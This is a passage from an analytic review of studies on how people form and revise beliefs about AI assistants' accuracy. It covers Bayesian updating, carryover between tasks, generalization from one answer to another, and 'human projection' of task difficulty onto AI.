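The average might describe people who always revise their estimates half as far as they should, or a mixture of people who revise fully and people who don't revise at all. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalyzes the data to separate these possibilities. Of the 7,200 changes in reported belief, 67.3% were exactly zero and 76.4% were smaller than five points. The table shows how the slope changes as unmoved reports are excluded.

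| Updates included | Slope | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All updates that could be compared with a Bayesian step | 0.49 | 0.41 to 0.59 |
| Without the tasks where "no change" described a person's reports best | 0.68 | 0.59 to 0.79 |
| Only tasks where the person's report moved at least twice | 0.72 | 0.62 to 0.84 |
| Only reports that moved | 0.95 | 0.83 to 1.08 |

The reports in the last row were selected by their outcome, and quite different ways of learning could produce the same figure, so the row does not show that people follow Bayes' rule whenever they pay attention.

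Suppose a Bayesian would raise their estimate by 4 points after each of several successes. One user ignores every other success, starting with the first, and moves the slider the full 4 points after the rest. Another raises their private estimate by only 2 points after every success, and moves the slider only when it is 4 points behind. Both sliders rise by 4 points after every second success. Each movement matches the Bayesian step exactly, even though the first user ignored half of the results and the second adjusted too little to all of them.

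Selection can also inflate the slope directly. If people react more strongly to some results than to others for unrelated reasons, the reports that visibly move tend to be the strong reactions. The researchers therefore treat 0.95 as a description of the reports that moved. This value doesn't show that prompting people to move the slider more often would make them better at learning.

An unmoved slider doesn't show that a user's belief stayed the same either. The change may have seemed too small to report, or the user may have been tired or had little incentive to report it. Rounding could also hide much of the change. Suppose a user starts at 90% and gives that prior as much weight as ten results. One success should raise their estimate by less than one percentage point. If they follow Bayes' rule perfectly but round to the nearest five, their slider should stay at 90 for three successes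 and move to 95 on the fourth.

Some evidence suggests that rounding matters. The reanalysis fitted 18 models to people's reports on each task. A model in which people round their answers, and may give results more or less weight than Bayes' rule does, predicted that 67.2% of reports would not change. The actual figure for the tasks in this comparison was 66.7%, while exact Bayesian updating predicted 4.9%. This doesn't prove that people were rounding, because the model allowed a different degree of rounding for each person and task.

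Strickland and colleagues cite research suggesting that people's estimates can also jump suddenly because changing an answer takes more effort than leaving it alone. In the ship experiments, the slider's default was 50%, so leaving it alone did not repeat the previous estimate. But this default created a different problem, because some students left the slider at 50% more than half the time. They were among the 20 students the researchers excluded because they seemed not to be engaging with the question.

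Still, rounding probably doesn't explain why some people's reports never changed in 30 rounds. The results they saw were about as far from their stated beliefs as other people's were. Their reports missed the assistant's actual accuracy by an average of 29.5 points at both the start and the end, while everyone else's average error fell from 30.5 points to 21.1. If they had privately learned as much as everyone else, their beliefs would have improved by about nine points, which is more than rounding to the nearest ten could usually hide. They may have learned nothing, or they may have stopped taking the question seriously.

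Biswas and colleagues found that AI literacy, self-confidence, trust in automation and success at the task did not predict whose estimates would stay the same. "No change" best described 42 people on all three tasks and 73 others on one or two. The results themselves were a better predictor, as people changed their reported estimates more often when a result was further from what they expected. They also did so more often in the first three rounds (about 37% of the time) than later (about 29% to 33%).

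Ten rounds are too few to show much about how any one person learns. The researchers simulated records of the same length from several of their models. The fitting procedure identified the right model for 60% of the records from the "no change" model and 40% of those from a model in which people learn at different rates from good and bad news. For four of the other five models tested, the figure was between 4% and 16%.

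### Whether reported beliefs predict delegation

People's reports did help predict what they did next. Biswas and colleagues used each person's latest stated belief in the assistant and self-confidence to predict whether they would let the assistant answer. For someone with an even chance of doing so, a belief in the assistant 20 points higher would raise that chance to about 59%, while self-confidence 20 points higher would lower it to about 42%, with the other factor held constant in each case.

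The researchers did not assign beliefs at random, so this doesn't prove that raising someone's belief in the assistant's ability would make them delegate more. People who like handing work over may also give the assistant higher ratings. But reports that were mostly noise would be unlikely to predict choices this well.

Delegation also depended on the type of task. At the same stated belief, the odds of delegating were more than twice as high for trips as for grammar, and about three times as high for pictures. Perhaps people thought judging a sentence themselves would be easier than planning a trip. Belief predicted delegation less well on the picture questions, where people often delegated regardless of what they believed.

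### When people react too little and too much

Psychologists have studied conservative updating since the 1960s, mostly by showing people coloured balls or chips and asking which of two containers they came from. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, point out that these studies rarely used weak evidence. A survey of the field lists over 500 sets of trials in 21 papers, all using evidence that should move a person from 50% to at least 60%.

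Their own experiment gave 500 people signals of 16 strengths. People reacted too little to strong signals but too much to weak ones, and the switch came at a signal that should move a person from 50% to 64%. The fitted curve was

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

where strength is the logarithm of the odds that the signal implies. According to this formula, a signal that should take someone from 50% to 90% takes them only to 83%, while one that should take them to 55% takes them to about 56.5%. The weakest signals had about twice the effect they should have had. The researchers suggest that people know which way to move but not exactly how far, so they treat every signal as closer to middling strength than it is. They found a similar pattern in sports betting and in the prices of stock options.

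A single result from an assistant is often weak evidence. If a user thinks the assistant is equally likely to have a success rate of 60% or 70%, a success should raise the probability of 70% from 50% to only 54%, and a failure should raise the probability of 60% from 50% to only 57%. The experiment with the simulated assistant found that users under-reacted to individual results, although they might be expected to over-react to evidence this weak.

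Part of the explanation may be that people pay too little attention to how much evidence they have. Augenblick and colleagues found that people under-react when they receive several signals instead of one. Ten weak results can add up to strong evidence. For example, nine successes in ten favour a success rate of 90% over one of 60% by nearly ten to one. A user could over-react to each new result and still give too little weight to the whole record. That fits the ship experiments, where the latest result had a large effect on estimates, but the estimates still lagged behind the truth.

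It fits the simulated assistant less well, because Biswas and colleagues measured reactions to single results. But the two benchmarks differ. In the container experiments, participants knew how informative each signal was. With the assistant, the required step depended on what participants had said about themselves, and errors in those answers could make participants look too conservative.

Bastianello and Imas (2026), in *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, offer a more general explanation. In their model, people start with a rough idea, based on experience, of how much new evidence should matter, then adjust it for the features of the situation, but only as far as they notice them. Ignoring one feature makes people under-react to strong evidence and over-react to weak evidence, while ignoring several can make them over-react to both. For someone judging an assistant, one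 such feature is how many results they have already seen. A user who ignores it will probably react too little to early results and too much to late ones.

People can also under-react and over-react within the same task. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (DGP stands for "data-generating process", meaning whatever lies behind the advice), Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) showed 377 people 160 photographs of faces. Participants estimated the chance that each person was over 21, saw an AI system's judgment of whether the person was more likely over or under 21, and could then revise their estimate. These estimates measured participants' beliefs about the face, not about the AI.

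When the AI classified someone as over 21, participants who had put the chance at 10% or less raised their average estimate from 2.5% to 31.8%, while those who had been just below 50% raised theirs by only about 8 points. By Bayes' rule, the first group revised too much and the second too little. The AI classified about 83% of the people who were over 21 as over 21, along with 30% of those who were not, so its verdict should raise an estimate of 2.5% to less than 7% and one of 45% to about 69%. Participants who were already at least 90% sure hardly changed their estimates when the AI agreed with them.

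The large changes may have been more sensible than they look. People's first estimates pointed to the right answer 62% of the time, while the AI was right 76% of the time, so someone who was nearly certain had good reason to become less certain when the AI disagreed. The small changes are harder to defend, because people were right 66% of the time after seeing the advice, ten percentage points less than if they had always followed it. Kovach and colleagues cite a study of radiologists who also gave too little weight to an AI's advice on X-rays.

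Participants also estimated the AI's accuracy at the end. Half of them had read at the start that it was about 76%, yet their average estimate was 68%, compared with 67% among those given no figure. Reading the figure made individual estimates more accurate, reducing the typical error from 18 points to 14. These participants had no feedback on whether the AI was right, so the result suggests that a published accuracy figure may only partly replace a user's own impression.

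Averages can also hide differences between people. *Belief updating*, an experiment on financial decisions, found no difference in the weight people gave to good and bad news. Updating was close to Bayes' rule on average, but individuals varied widely. Likewise, a slope of 0.52 for the simulated assistant doesn't mean that a typical user moves about half as far as they should.

### Where starting beliefs come from

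People's general attitude to automation strongly affected their initial estimates. Before the experiment, participants completed a questionnaire that scored how readily they trust automated systems from 1 to 5. Each additional point on that scale was associated with an initial estimate about 8.4 percentage points higher. For someone who starts at 60% and gives that prior as much weight as ten observed results, roughly one and a half failures would lower the estimate by the same amount.

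AI literacy, also measured by questionnaire, had a smaller effect than trust. Each extra point of literacy was associated with a starting belief 2.3 points higher, and controlling for literacy only reduced the effect of trust to 7.3 points. People who know more about AI may have learned from good experiences with it, or enthusiasts may both use AI more and expect more of it. The experiment can't show whether their higher expectations were more accurate, because the assistant's accuracy was scripted and doesn't reflect how well real assistants perform.

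Only the starting beliefs for the first task came before any feedback, although Biswas and colleagues describe all of them that way. The other two thirds came before the second or third task, when people had already watched the assistant for ten or twenty rounds. The analysis adjusts for a task's position in the sequence, but not for what each person had seen.

### What people carry over to the next task

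Experience on one task may affect what people expect on the next, an effect called *carryover*. In the researchers' main analysis, a belief 10 points higher at the end of one task went with a starting belief 3 points higher on the next. In a simpler regression, the figure was 4.3 points. The researchers consider any carryover irrational because they expect a rational user to start afresh on an unrelated task.

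But starting afresh is rational only if the user knows the tasks are unrelated. People in the experiment were not told how the tasks were related or asked what they believed about it, so carryover alone doesn't show that they were irrational. They also had little other basis for their estimates. After adjusting for the previous belief, people expected about the same accuracy on all three tasks, although the script made the assistant three times as accurate on pictures as on grammar.

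Even a weak correlation between the assistant's reliability on two tasks would justify as much carryover as the researchers found. Someone who is equally unsure about its reliability on each task, and thinks the correlation is 0.3, should carry over about 30% of any change in belief. If the grammar results lower their estimate for grammar by 20 points, they should lower their estimate for trips by 6. Carryover of this size is a mistake only if the user has reason to think the correlation is lower.

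The link between successive beliefs is also a flawed measure of carryover because people who start afresh on each task can produce the same link. Suppose an optimist starts every task at 80% and a pessimist at 50%, and each gives their starting belief as much weight as ten results. After six successes in ten, the optimist is at 70% and the pessimist at 55%. Both then return to their original starting beliefs for the next task. The optimist has both the higher final belief and the higher next starting belief, although neither person has carried anything over.

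The main analysis allows for some of these differences between people. When the researchers compared each person only with themselves, the effect of a 10-point difference shrank to 0.4 points and was no longer statistically significant. This figure is probably too low because each person changed tasks only twice. Someone who happened to start the second task with an unusually high belief would tend to finish it high as well, then start the third closer to their normal level. In this comparison, that drop looks like negative carryover and cancels some of the real effect.

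The best evidence that people carried beliefs from one task to the next comes from the assistant's actual accuracy on the previous task, because the order of the tasks did not depend on people's attitudes. When accuracy on one task was 10 points higher, people's starting belief on the next was about 0.9 points higher. The assistant was 60 points more accurate on pictures than on grammar, so people who had just done the picture task started about 5 points higher than those who had just done the grammar task. If people's priors carried as much weight as ten results, Bayes' rule would produce a 30-point gap in belief by the end of the first task, and updating at half that rate would produce a 15-point gap. With priors of about that strength, people therefore carried over roughly 18% to 35% of what they had learned. The link between accuracy and later starting belief disappeared once the researchers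 also controlled for people's final belief on the previous task, which suggests that the results affected later expectations mainly by changing that belief.

A better test would check whether people carry over more when they should. One group could use an assistant that is good or bad at everything, and another could use one whose performance on one task doesn't predict its performance on the next. The existing data also allow a partial test. Someone who has just seen the assistant do well on pictures and badly on grammar has learned that it is uneven, and should carry less over to the third task than to the second. The published analyses don't check this because they assume carryover is the same in both cases.

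## What users infer about one question from the answer to another

A user who has seen an assistant answer one question usually wants to know how it will do on a different one. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan call this step the *human generalization function*. It gives the probability that a person assigns to a model answering question *x* correctly after seeing its answer to another question, *x*′:

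*b*(*x* | *x*′, *f*)

Here *f* is the model. Subtracting *b*(*x* | *f*), the probability the person gave beforehand, gives the change in belief. The function describes what people infer, whether or not they follow Bayes' rule. It covers the effect of a single answer, whereas Biswas and colleagues studied carryover between whole tasks of ten rounds.

### Which answers change beliefs

Vafa and colleagues measured the function with an online survey. Respondents estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered another question and could revise their estimate. Each person judged 15 pairs of questions. The questions covered 79 kinds of task, from school chemistry and law to logic puzzles. The dataset contains 18,972 judgements, of which 492 are majority verdicts from at least eight people on the same pair.

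When the researchers paired questions at random, the answer to one question usually did not change people's beliefs about the other. So they ran the survey in stages. After each stage, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change beliefs, and then mostly showed people the pairs it predicted would do so. As a result, belief changes are much more common in the dataset than they would be for random pairs.

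These respondents didn't know which model they were judging, so any answer, even one about a television sitcom, was a clue to how well it would do on other subjects, including arithmetic. Suppose a respondent thinks the model is equally likely to be a strong one that gets 90% of all questions right or a weak one that gets 50% right. The starting estimate is 70% for every question. One wrong answer, on any subject, should lower the estimate for all the others to 57%, and one right answer should raise it to 76%. Rounding may have hidden a change of six points in some respondents' estimates, but it was less likely to hide one of 13. Many respondents probably treated the questions as unrelated, even though they had some reason to revise their estimates.

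Wrong answers changed beliefs more often than right ones. For 10,000 random pairs of questions, BERT's average predicted probability of a change was 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one, and the survey responses showed the same pattern. Both figures are probably too high, because BERT was trained on a survey that over-represented pairs likely to change beliefs. The gap could arise without bias, because a failure should lower a high estimate more than a success raises it, and people are more likely to report larger changes.

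The researchers also tested how well the wording of two questions predicts whether a belief will change. They measured this with AUC, the probability that a predictor gives a higher score to a random pair of questions that changed beliefs than to a random pair that didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect predictor gives 1. A predictor that used only whether the first answer was right had an AUC of 0.60. Adding whether the two questions came from the same kind of task raised it to 0.69, and BERT, a language model that used the full text, reached 0.81. People's inferences therefore follow a pattern that depends on more than the kind of task.

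The predictor that used the subject label also did much better when the first answer was right (AUC 0.68) than when it was wrong (AUC 0.56). This suggests that a success mainly changes what people expect on the same kind of task, while a failure also changes what they expect on other kinds.

The 0.81 figure comes from an easier test than ordinary use would be. Two thirds of the test pairs were among the 1% that BERT had earlier ranked most likely to change beliefs, and the rest were among the 1% it had ranked least likely. Even so, only 43% of the test pairs changed the majority's belief, so at most about 65% of the top-ranked pairs did.

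Some respondents explained their answers. One thought the model had a database of questions that had already been answered. Another expected it to get a question right because it was "just math". These people based their expectations on ideas about how computers work, not just on what they would expect of a person.

### How a better model can do worse in use

Developers usually test models on a fixed set of questions. On such a test, a model that answers everything a rival can answer, and more besides, can't score lower than the rival. Vafa and colleagues point out that this no longer holds when users choose the questions. They define a model's performance in use as

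Σ *h*(*x* | *f*) × *t*(*x*, *f*)

where *h* is the share of the user's requests to model *f* that consist of question *x*, and *t* is 1 if the model answers it correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The sum runs over all questions. A better model has more questions with a *t* of 1, but it may also lead the user to ask more of the questions it gets wrong.

Their example compares two models. One can only do arithmetic, and the other can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. Suppose a user has 100 questions of each of the three kinds. After trying the weaker model, the user correctly concludes that it can only do arithmetic, gives it only the arithmetic questions, and gets 100 right answers. After seeing the stronger model succeed at arithmetic and multivariable calculus, the user assumes it can do all mathematics and gives it all 300 questions.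 It gets 200 right, so its accuracy on the questions it is given is 67%, compared with 100% for the weaker model.

The user is not necessarily worse off, because the stronger model also gave twice as many right answers. If a right answer gains the user 1 and a wrong one loses *c*, the weaker model gives a net gain of 100 and the stronger one 200 − 100*c*. A user who misjudges the stronger model is therefore worse off with it only if *c* is above 1, meaning a mistake loses more than a right answer gains. A student who checks every answer against the back of the book might still prefer the stronger model.

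The researchers also prove that a reversal is possible for any two such models, as long as the better one gets something wrong and the weaker one gets something right. In the proof, a user asks the better model only a question it gets wrong and the weaker model only a question it gets right. Better test scores therefore don't guarantee better results in use, but the proof doesn't show how often real users behave anything like this.

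### The test on eight models

To see whether this happens in practice, Vafa and colleagues compared eight models' answers with what people would expect of them. They drew 500 random pairs of questions and scored each pair as

*yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

where *y* is 1 if the model got the second question right and 0 if it didn't, and *b* is the belief that it would. The score is high when belief is high for right answers and low for wrong ones. The weight α represents the cost of mistakes, and corresponds to a user who needs a confidence of α / (1 + α) before relying on the model. An α of 1 means 50% confidence, and an α of 99 means 99%. The researchers rescaled the averages so that 1 is the highest possible score.

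The researchers used BERT to simulate the beliefs in this test rather than asking people to state them. Where BERT predicted no change, they left the belief at its starting value. Otherwise, they adjusted it towards the average belief that survey respondents had reported after a right or wrong answer.

| Model | Score when users need 50% confidence | Score when users need 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
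| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| Mistral Instruct (7B) | 0.517 | 0.384 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| Llama-2 (13B) | 0.499 | 0.386 |
| StripedHyena Nous (7B) | 0.495 | 0.384 |
| Llama-2 (7B) | 0.494 | 0.388 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 has the best score in the first column and the worst in the second, while Alpaca, a much weaker model, has the reverse. The researchers conclude that larger models can give people false confidence. But the scores in the second column differ by at most 0.013, compared with 0.103 in the first, and the researchers gave no margins of error. With a different scoring rule, GPT-4 was still the best of the eight models at 95% confidence and ranked last only at 99%.

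The 99% column depends almost entirely on questions that the models got wrong. The scores there imply that the simulated user gave GPT-4 roughly a 62% chance of answering those questions correctly and Alpaca roughly 61%. The simulation didn't factor in which model was answering, so these estimates could differ only because GPT-4 got more of the first questions right. Each right answer slightly raised the simulated user's estimate for the second question, including when GPT-4 then got it wrong.

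The scoring rule also penalises justified optimism. Suppose a user knows that one model gets 80% of questions right and another 40%, and assigns those probabilities to every question. With an α of 99, the stronger model scores 0.22 and the weaker one 0.60, although the user has overestimated neither. A low score at 99% is therefore poor evidence of false confidence. The rule also does not apply the 99% threshold to individual questions, whereas a user who insisted on 99% confidence would not hand over a question with a 62% chance of success.

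Some examples from the survey are more direct evidence because they involve beliefs that real people stated. In one, Llama-2 (70B) correctly worked out where Claire ended up after a series of position swaps in a football team. Respondents who saw this became more confident that the model could solve a nearly identical puzzle about Alice, which it got wrong. In another, the model calculated an economic quantity correctly and then failed at basic arithmetic. The researchers chose these cases as illustrations, so the examples don't show how common such mistakes are.

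All eight models are now several generations old, and their ranking is only of historical interest. Later research has mostly extended the argument instead of repeating the test on newer models.

### Why expectations that suit people can mislead

Vafa and colleagues also ran a small experiment on whether people are better at predicting when other people will answer correctly than when models will. Respondents saw school chemistry questions and logic puzzles, and knew that some answers came from people and others from AI systems, but not which. When they were confident that the next answer would be right, it was right more often if a person had given it. Accuracy rose with respondents' confidence when people had answered, but the relationship was much less clear for models.

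MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024), a news article about the research, reports that participants did quite well at judging people and much worse at judging models. That conclusion is broad for an experiment with 585 pairs of questions on two subjects and human answers from only 15 people. Because respondents didn't know who had answered, the experiment can't show that they reason badly about AI when they know they are judging it. It does suggest that a person's right answer predicts their next answer better than a model's right answer predicts the model's next one.

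One possible reason users infer how an assistant will answer one question from its answer to another is that people misunderstand a concept in only a limited number of ways. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that exams rely on this. A student who can define a haiku can almost always recognise one, so the examiner doesn't need to test both. If a model can fail in ways that no person would, success on the same exam question is weaker evidence that it understands the concept.

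"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested whether seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could use concepts they had defined correctly. The models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. For the concepts they had defined correctly, they failed 40% of the time both when producing an example and when editing one. They misjudged whether something was an example just over a quarter of the time, compared with half the time for random guessing. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly and then wrote lines that didn't fit it.

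A user should infer little from a model's correct definition of a concept, because the user already expected it to be correct. If a model defines 94.2% of concepts correctly, a correct definition can raise the probability that it can use the concept by a factor of at most 1 / 0.942, or about 1.06. A user who put that probability at 60% should raise it to no more than 64%. A much larger increase might be reasonable for a student, because students who can't use a concept often can't define it either.

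Mancoridis and colleagues simulated a stricter exam that required a model to define a concept and also classify several examples correctly. Passing it was only a slightly better sign that the model would get ten further questions right. The experiment tested models, not users' beliefs, and newer models may do better on all these tasks. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues more generally that people's intuitions about how AI performance carries over from one task to another are badly wrong, because models lack some of the processes behind human performance. One of these is noticing and correcting one's own errors, which lets a competent person make up for a weakness.

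Ashesh Rambachan, who worked on the survey, told MIT that people may get better at judging models as they gain experience with them. The survey can't test this because respondents saw only one answer before revising each estimate. It also assumes the same function for everyone, although a programmer and a novelist might draw different conclusions from the same answer.

### How predictable a model's successes are

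Better judgement helps only if a model's successes follow a pattern users could learn. Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) tested this in *PredictaBoard*, using statistical predictors instead of people. They trained 12 predictors for each of 41 models on the wording of exam questions and which ones the model had answered correctly. On new questions from the same exam, most predictors did little better than guessing, and the best had an AUC of about 0.7. The predictors did even worse on a different collection of puzzles.

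These predictors were simple, and Pacchiardi and colleagues cite others that worked well on different tests. A user who sees the model's answer also has more information than the wording of the question provides. But the predictors were trained on thousands of results, so a user who has seen one right answer should be cautious about expecting right answers to other questions. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) cites a finding by Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, that people were only marginally better than chance at predicting which questions GPT-4 would get right. It also cites research in which people's predictions became less reliable as models became more capable.

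*PredictaBoard* supports one part of the argument about better models, that the most suitable model can depend on how many errors a user can tolerate. Pacchiardi and colleagues calculated what share of questions a user could hand over to a model, on a predictor's advice, while keeping errors below 20%, 10% or 5%. The combination of model and predictor that allowed the largest share changed with the limit, even though nobody's intuitions were involved.

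### When a better model changes how much people check

In the calculus example, the user hands over the wrong questions. A stronger model can also do harm if people hand over the right tasks but put too little work into them. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) analyses a worker with limited time who completes projects with an AI. More effort on each project raises its chance of success but leaves time for fewer projects.

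If the worker judges the AI accurately, a more capable AI always improves the combined results, because the worker can safely spend less time on each project and complete more of them. If the worker overestimates the AI, they cut their effort too far. Over some range of capability, the extra failures outweigh the AI's improvement, so the combined results get worse as the AI gets better. A worker who underestimates the AI still benefits from improvements, but more slowly, because they keep doing checks they no longer need.

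This mathematical model uses no data on users, so it can't show how often the decline occurs. But Qi and Wang cite a 2025 experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which software developers expected AI tools to make them more than 20% faster. Afterwards, the developers still believed the tools had saved them time, although they took 19% longer with them. The tools were much weaker than current ones, and the developers misjudged their own speed, which is different from misjudging which tasks the AI could do.

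## Whether failures on easy tasks count for more

A user who sees an assistant fail at something a child could do will probably think less of it than if it had failed at something hard. This is usually a sound way to judge people. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) argues that users also judge AI this way, which it calls *human projection*, although the tasks that are hard for people may not be the ones that are hard for an AI. Human projection may explain part of the human generalization function, since it predicts which answers will change a user's mind most.

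### What an easy failure reveals about a person

In their theory, the user thinks of ability as a single quantity. Abler agents do better on every task, and every agent does worse on harder tasks. Success on a hard task is strong evidence of high ability, and failure on an easy one is strong evidence of low ability. The user also judges how hard a task is for the AI partly by how hard it is for people:

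perceived AI difficulty = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × actual AI difficulty

Here λ is the degree of projection, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. Dreyfuss and Raux derive the formula by assuming that the user has only a vague impression of what is hard for the AI and combines it with a prior centred on what is hard for people. The vaguer the impression, the larger λ is.

Suppose a law firm takes on a trainee who is equally likely to be strong or weak. Strong trainees pass 98% of easy tasks and 70% of hard ones, while weak trainees pass 80% and 20%. The table shows what the firm should believe about the trainee after one result.

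| Result | Chance if strong | Chance if weak | Probability that the trainee is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails an easy task | 2% | 20% | 9% |
| Fails a hard task | 30% | 80% | 27% |
| Passes an easy task | 98% | 80% | 55% |
| Passes a hard task | 70% | 20% | 78% |

The first figure is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.20). A failure on an easy task counts for more because weak trainees fail easy tasks ten times as often as strong trainees do, but fail hard tasks less than three times as often.

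The strength of a failure as evidence depends on the ratio of weak trainees' failure rate to strong trainees' failure rate, not on how easy the task is. If weak trainees passed 97% of easy tasks, a failure on one would leave a 40% chance that the trainee was strong, because strong trainees would fail nearly as often. That failure would then be weaker evidence than a failure on a hard task.

Now suppose the firm buys an AI assistant instead, and how hard a task is for people has no bearing on whether the assistant passes it. A strong assistant passes 84% of tasks of either type and a weak one passes 50%, which are the trainees' averages over an even mix. Any failure should then leave a 24% chance that the assistant is strong. A lawyer who judges it like a trainee will put that chance at 9% after it fails an easy task, which is far too low, and at 27% after it fails a hard one, which is about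 right. If the tasks that are easy for people were the hard ones for the assistant, the correct chance would be 27% after it failed a task people find easy and 9% after it failed one they find hard, the reverse of the figures for a trainee.

The car wash errand is a real example of a failure that reveals little about general ability. Nearly every model in that test made the mistake, so it hardly helps distinguish good models from bad ones. A user who sees it has good reason to expect mistakes on similar errands, but much less reason to expect them in tax advice.

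### Predictions about school mathematics

To test whether people project, Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 multiple-choice questions from TIMSS, an international mathematics test for schools. They measured each question's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. Adults were right about 95% of the time on the easiest tenth of the questions and 21% of the time on the hardest tenth. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 got just over 82% of the questions right, and whether it got a question right was unrelated to how hard the question was for adults.

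In the study, 222 people predicted whether a randomly chosen adult had answered particular questions correctly, and 911 others predicted whether ChatGPT had. The average estimate for ChatGPT was 80%, very close to its actual accuracy. But people overrated ChatGPT on easy questions and underrated it on hard ones, with estimates falling from about 90% on the easiest questions to 65% on the hardest.

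Estimates for other adults fell about twice as steeply as those for ChatGPT, from 85% to 30%. People may project only partly onto AI. Or they may project fully but think AI is better at mathematics, in which case they would expect it to do well even on hard questions. Dreyfuss and Raux found some support for the second explanation. Among the 10% of participants most optimistic about other adults, estimates for those adults fell about as gently as those for ChatGPT. However, estimates that are mostly close to 100% will fall gently whatever the reasoning behind them.

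People seem to start with a higher opinion of AI. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had 203 people answer sets of 12 trivia questions and estimate how another person or an AI had done on them. Without feedback, participants expected the AI to get 3.0 more questions right than they had themselves, compared with 0.8 more for another person. They also expected the AI's performance to vary less between types of problem. Feedback reduced the difference, but after many sets, participants still rated the more accurate AIs about 0.6 questions higher than people of similar accuracy.

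How much projection misleads people depends on the AI. Dreyfuss and Raux also gave the test to GPT-4, whose success rate hardly varied with human difficulty, and to Bard, then Google's chatbot. Bard's success rate fell by about 0.3 percentage points for each extra percentage point of adults who got a question wrong, almost exactly the rate of decline people expected of ChatGPT. Someone with the same expectations of Bard would have overestimated its success rate but been right about how much worse it did on harder questions.

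All three models are long out of date, and the tasks where human difficulty is a misleading guide to model performance have changed. The visual problems described earlier, which people found easy and leading models mostly failed, are a recent example.

### How much one result changed predictions

People predict in advance that AI will have trouble with the same questions they do. Dreyfuss and Raux also tested whether seeing a failure on an easy question changes people's expectations more than seeing one on a hard question. Participants estimated the chance that ChatGPT or a human adult had answered a hard question correctly. They then saw how the same agent had done on a different question, either easy or hard, and could revise their estimate. In this part of the experiment, 809 people judged ChatGPT and 231 judged human adults.

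The next table uses the researchers' estimated slopes to compare a question that 10% of adults get wrong with one that 80% get wrong. The last column gives the same comparison for the trainee when the firm is predicting success on a hard task.

| Comparison | ChatGPT | Other adults | Trainee example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra rise after a hard success, compared with an easy one | 11 points | 14 points | 11 points |
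| Extra fall after an easy failure, compared with a hard one | 5 points | 11 points | 9 points |

Easy failures counted for more than hard ones, but the difference for ChatGPT was only about half as large as for other adults, and about half as large as the difference between hard and easy successes. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people may also judge by how similar two tasks are. Participants were always predicting a hard question, so a failure on an easy one may have seemed less relevant. If so, easy failures might lower expectations for other easy tasks more, but the experiment didn't test this.

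*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) found a similar pattern, using people's own success to indicate how easy a task was. Participants tried to pick out an image they had seen before, received a recommendation from an automated aid, and then chose again. Trust rose more after a correct recommendation if the person had first answered wrong, but fell only marginally more after an incorrect one if the person had first answered right.

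Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call projection an error. Most users know little about how an assistant works or whether its training covered tasks like theirs, so how hard a task is for people may be the best guide they have. A user who ignored human difficulty and learned about each task separately would avoid false inferences but would need to see many more results. Projection becomes harder to defend once the user has seen enough results to tell that human difficulty is a poor guide to that assistant's performance.

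### Handing over too many tasks

Projection can also lead people to give an AI the wrong work. Suppose an AI gets 66% of both easy and hard problems right, while people get 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones. The best policy is to give the AI only the hard problems. But someone who follows this policy and projects fully will see the AI far outperform people on hard problems, conclude that it is more capable in general, and start giving it the easy ones too.

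Dreyfuss and Raux prove that, in their model, a user who projects fully never settles on using the AI for only one of the two types of task. Using it for neither is always stable, because the user then sees no results that could correct a low opinion of it. Using it for both is stable if its combined performance on them implies greater ability than people have.

The researchers tested part of this with the success rates given above. Participants assigned each of 60 mathematics problems, 30 easy and 30 hard, to a person or an AI, then saw whether the answer was right. At the end, they chose who would do ten more problems of each type. For some participants, the AI was named "Morgan" and had a human-like logo, and the instructions described it as actively doing things. For others, the instructions called the same AI a "black box" and avoided comparing it with a person. The researchers expected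 this neutral presentation to reduce projection.

With Morgan, 34% of participants gave the AI both types of problem, compared with 15% with the black box. This result comes from only 117 people in a second round of the experiment, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 4 to 35 percentage points. The preregistered plan for *Dynamic AI Adoption under Anthropomorphic Beliefs* (Raux, 2024) was for 300 to 320 people. The first round had 309, and the neutral black-box presentation also made them less likely to give the AI both types of problem, but it did not make them more likely to choose the best policy.

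Dreyfuss and Raux concluded that many people in the first round had misjudged which problems were harder for humans. They repeated the experiment with the problems labelled "grade school" and "high school", and reported less over-adoption and better decisions. The labels were a sensible correction, but the researchers added them after seeing the first results. The reduction in over-adoption, which appeared in both rounds, is therefore better established than its size or the improvement in decisions.

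Participants who gave the AI every problem did only slightly worse than under the best policy, with an expected 66% of the final problems right instead of 72%. Giving the AI nothing would have lowered this to about 50%, because people do so badly on the hard problems. The experiment was designed to detect over-adoption, so it provides little evidence on whether projection also leads people to make the larger mistake of giving the AI nothing.

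It is also unclear whether the neutral presentation worked by reducing projection, because it lowered people's opinion of the AI in general. The table shows the average beliefs that Dreyfuss and Raux report for the two groups.

| Estimated AI success rate | Morgan | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problems, before practice | 89% | 75% |
| Hard problems, before practice | 79% | 63% |
| Easy problems, after practice | 71% | 61% |
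| Hard problems, after practice | 70% | 65% |

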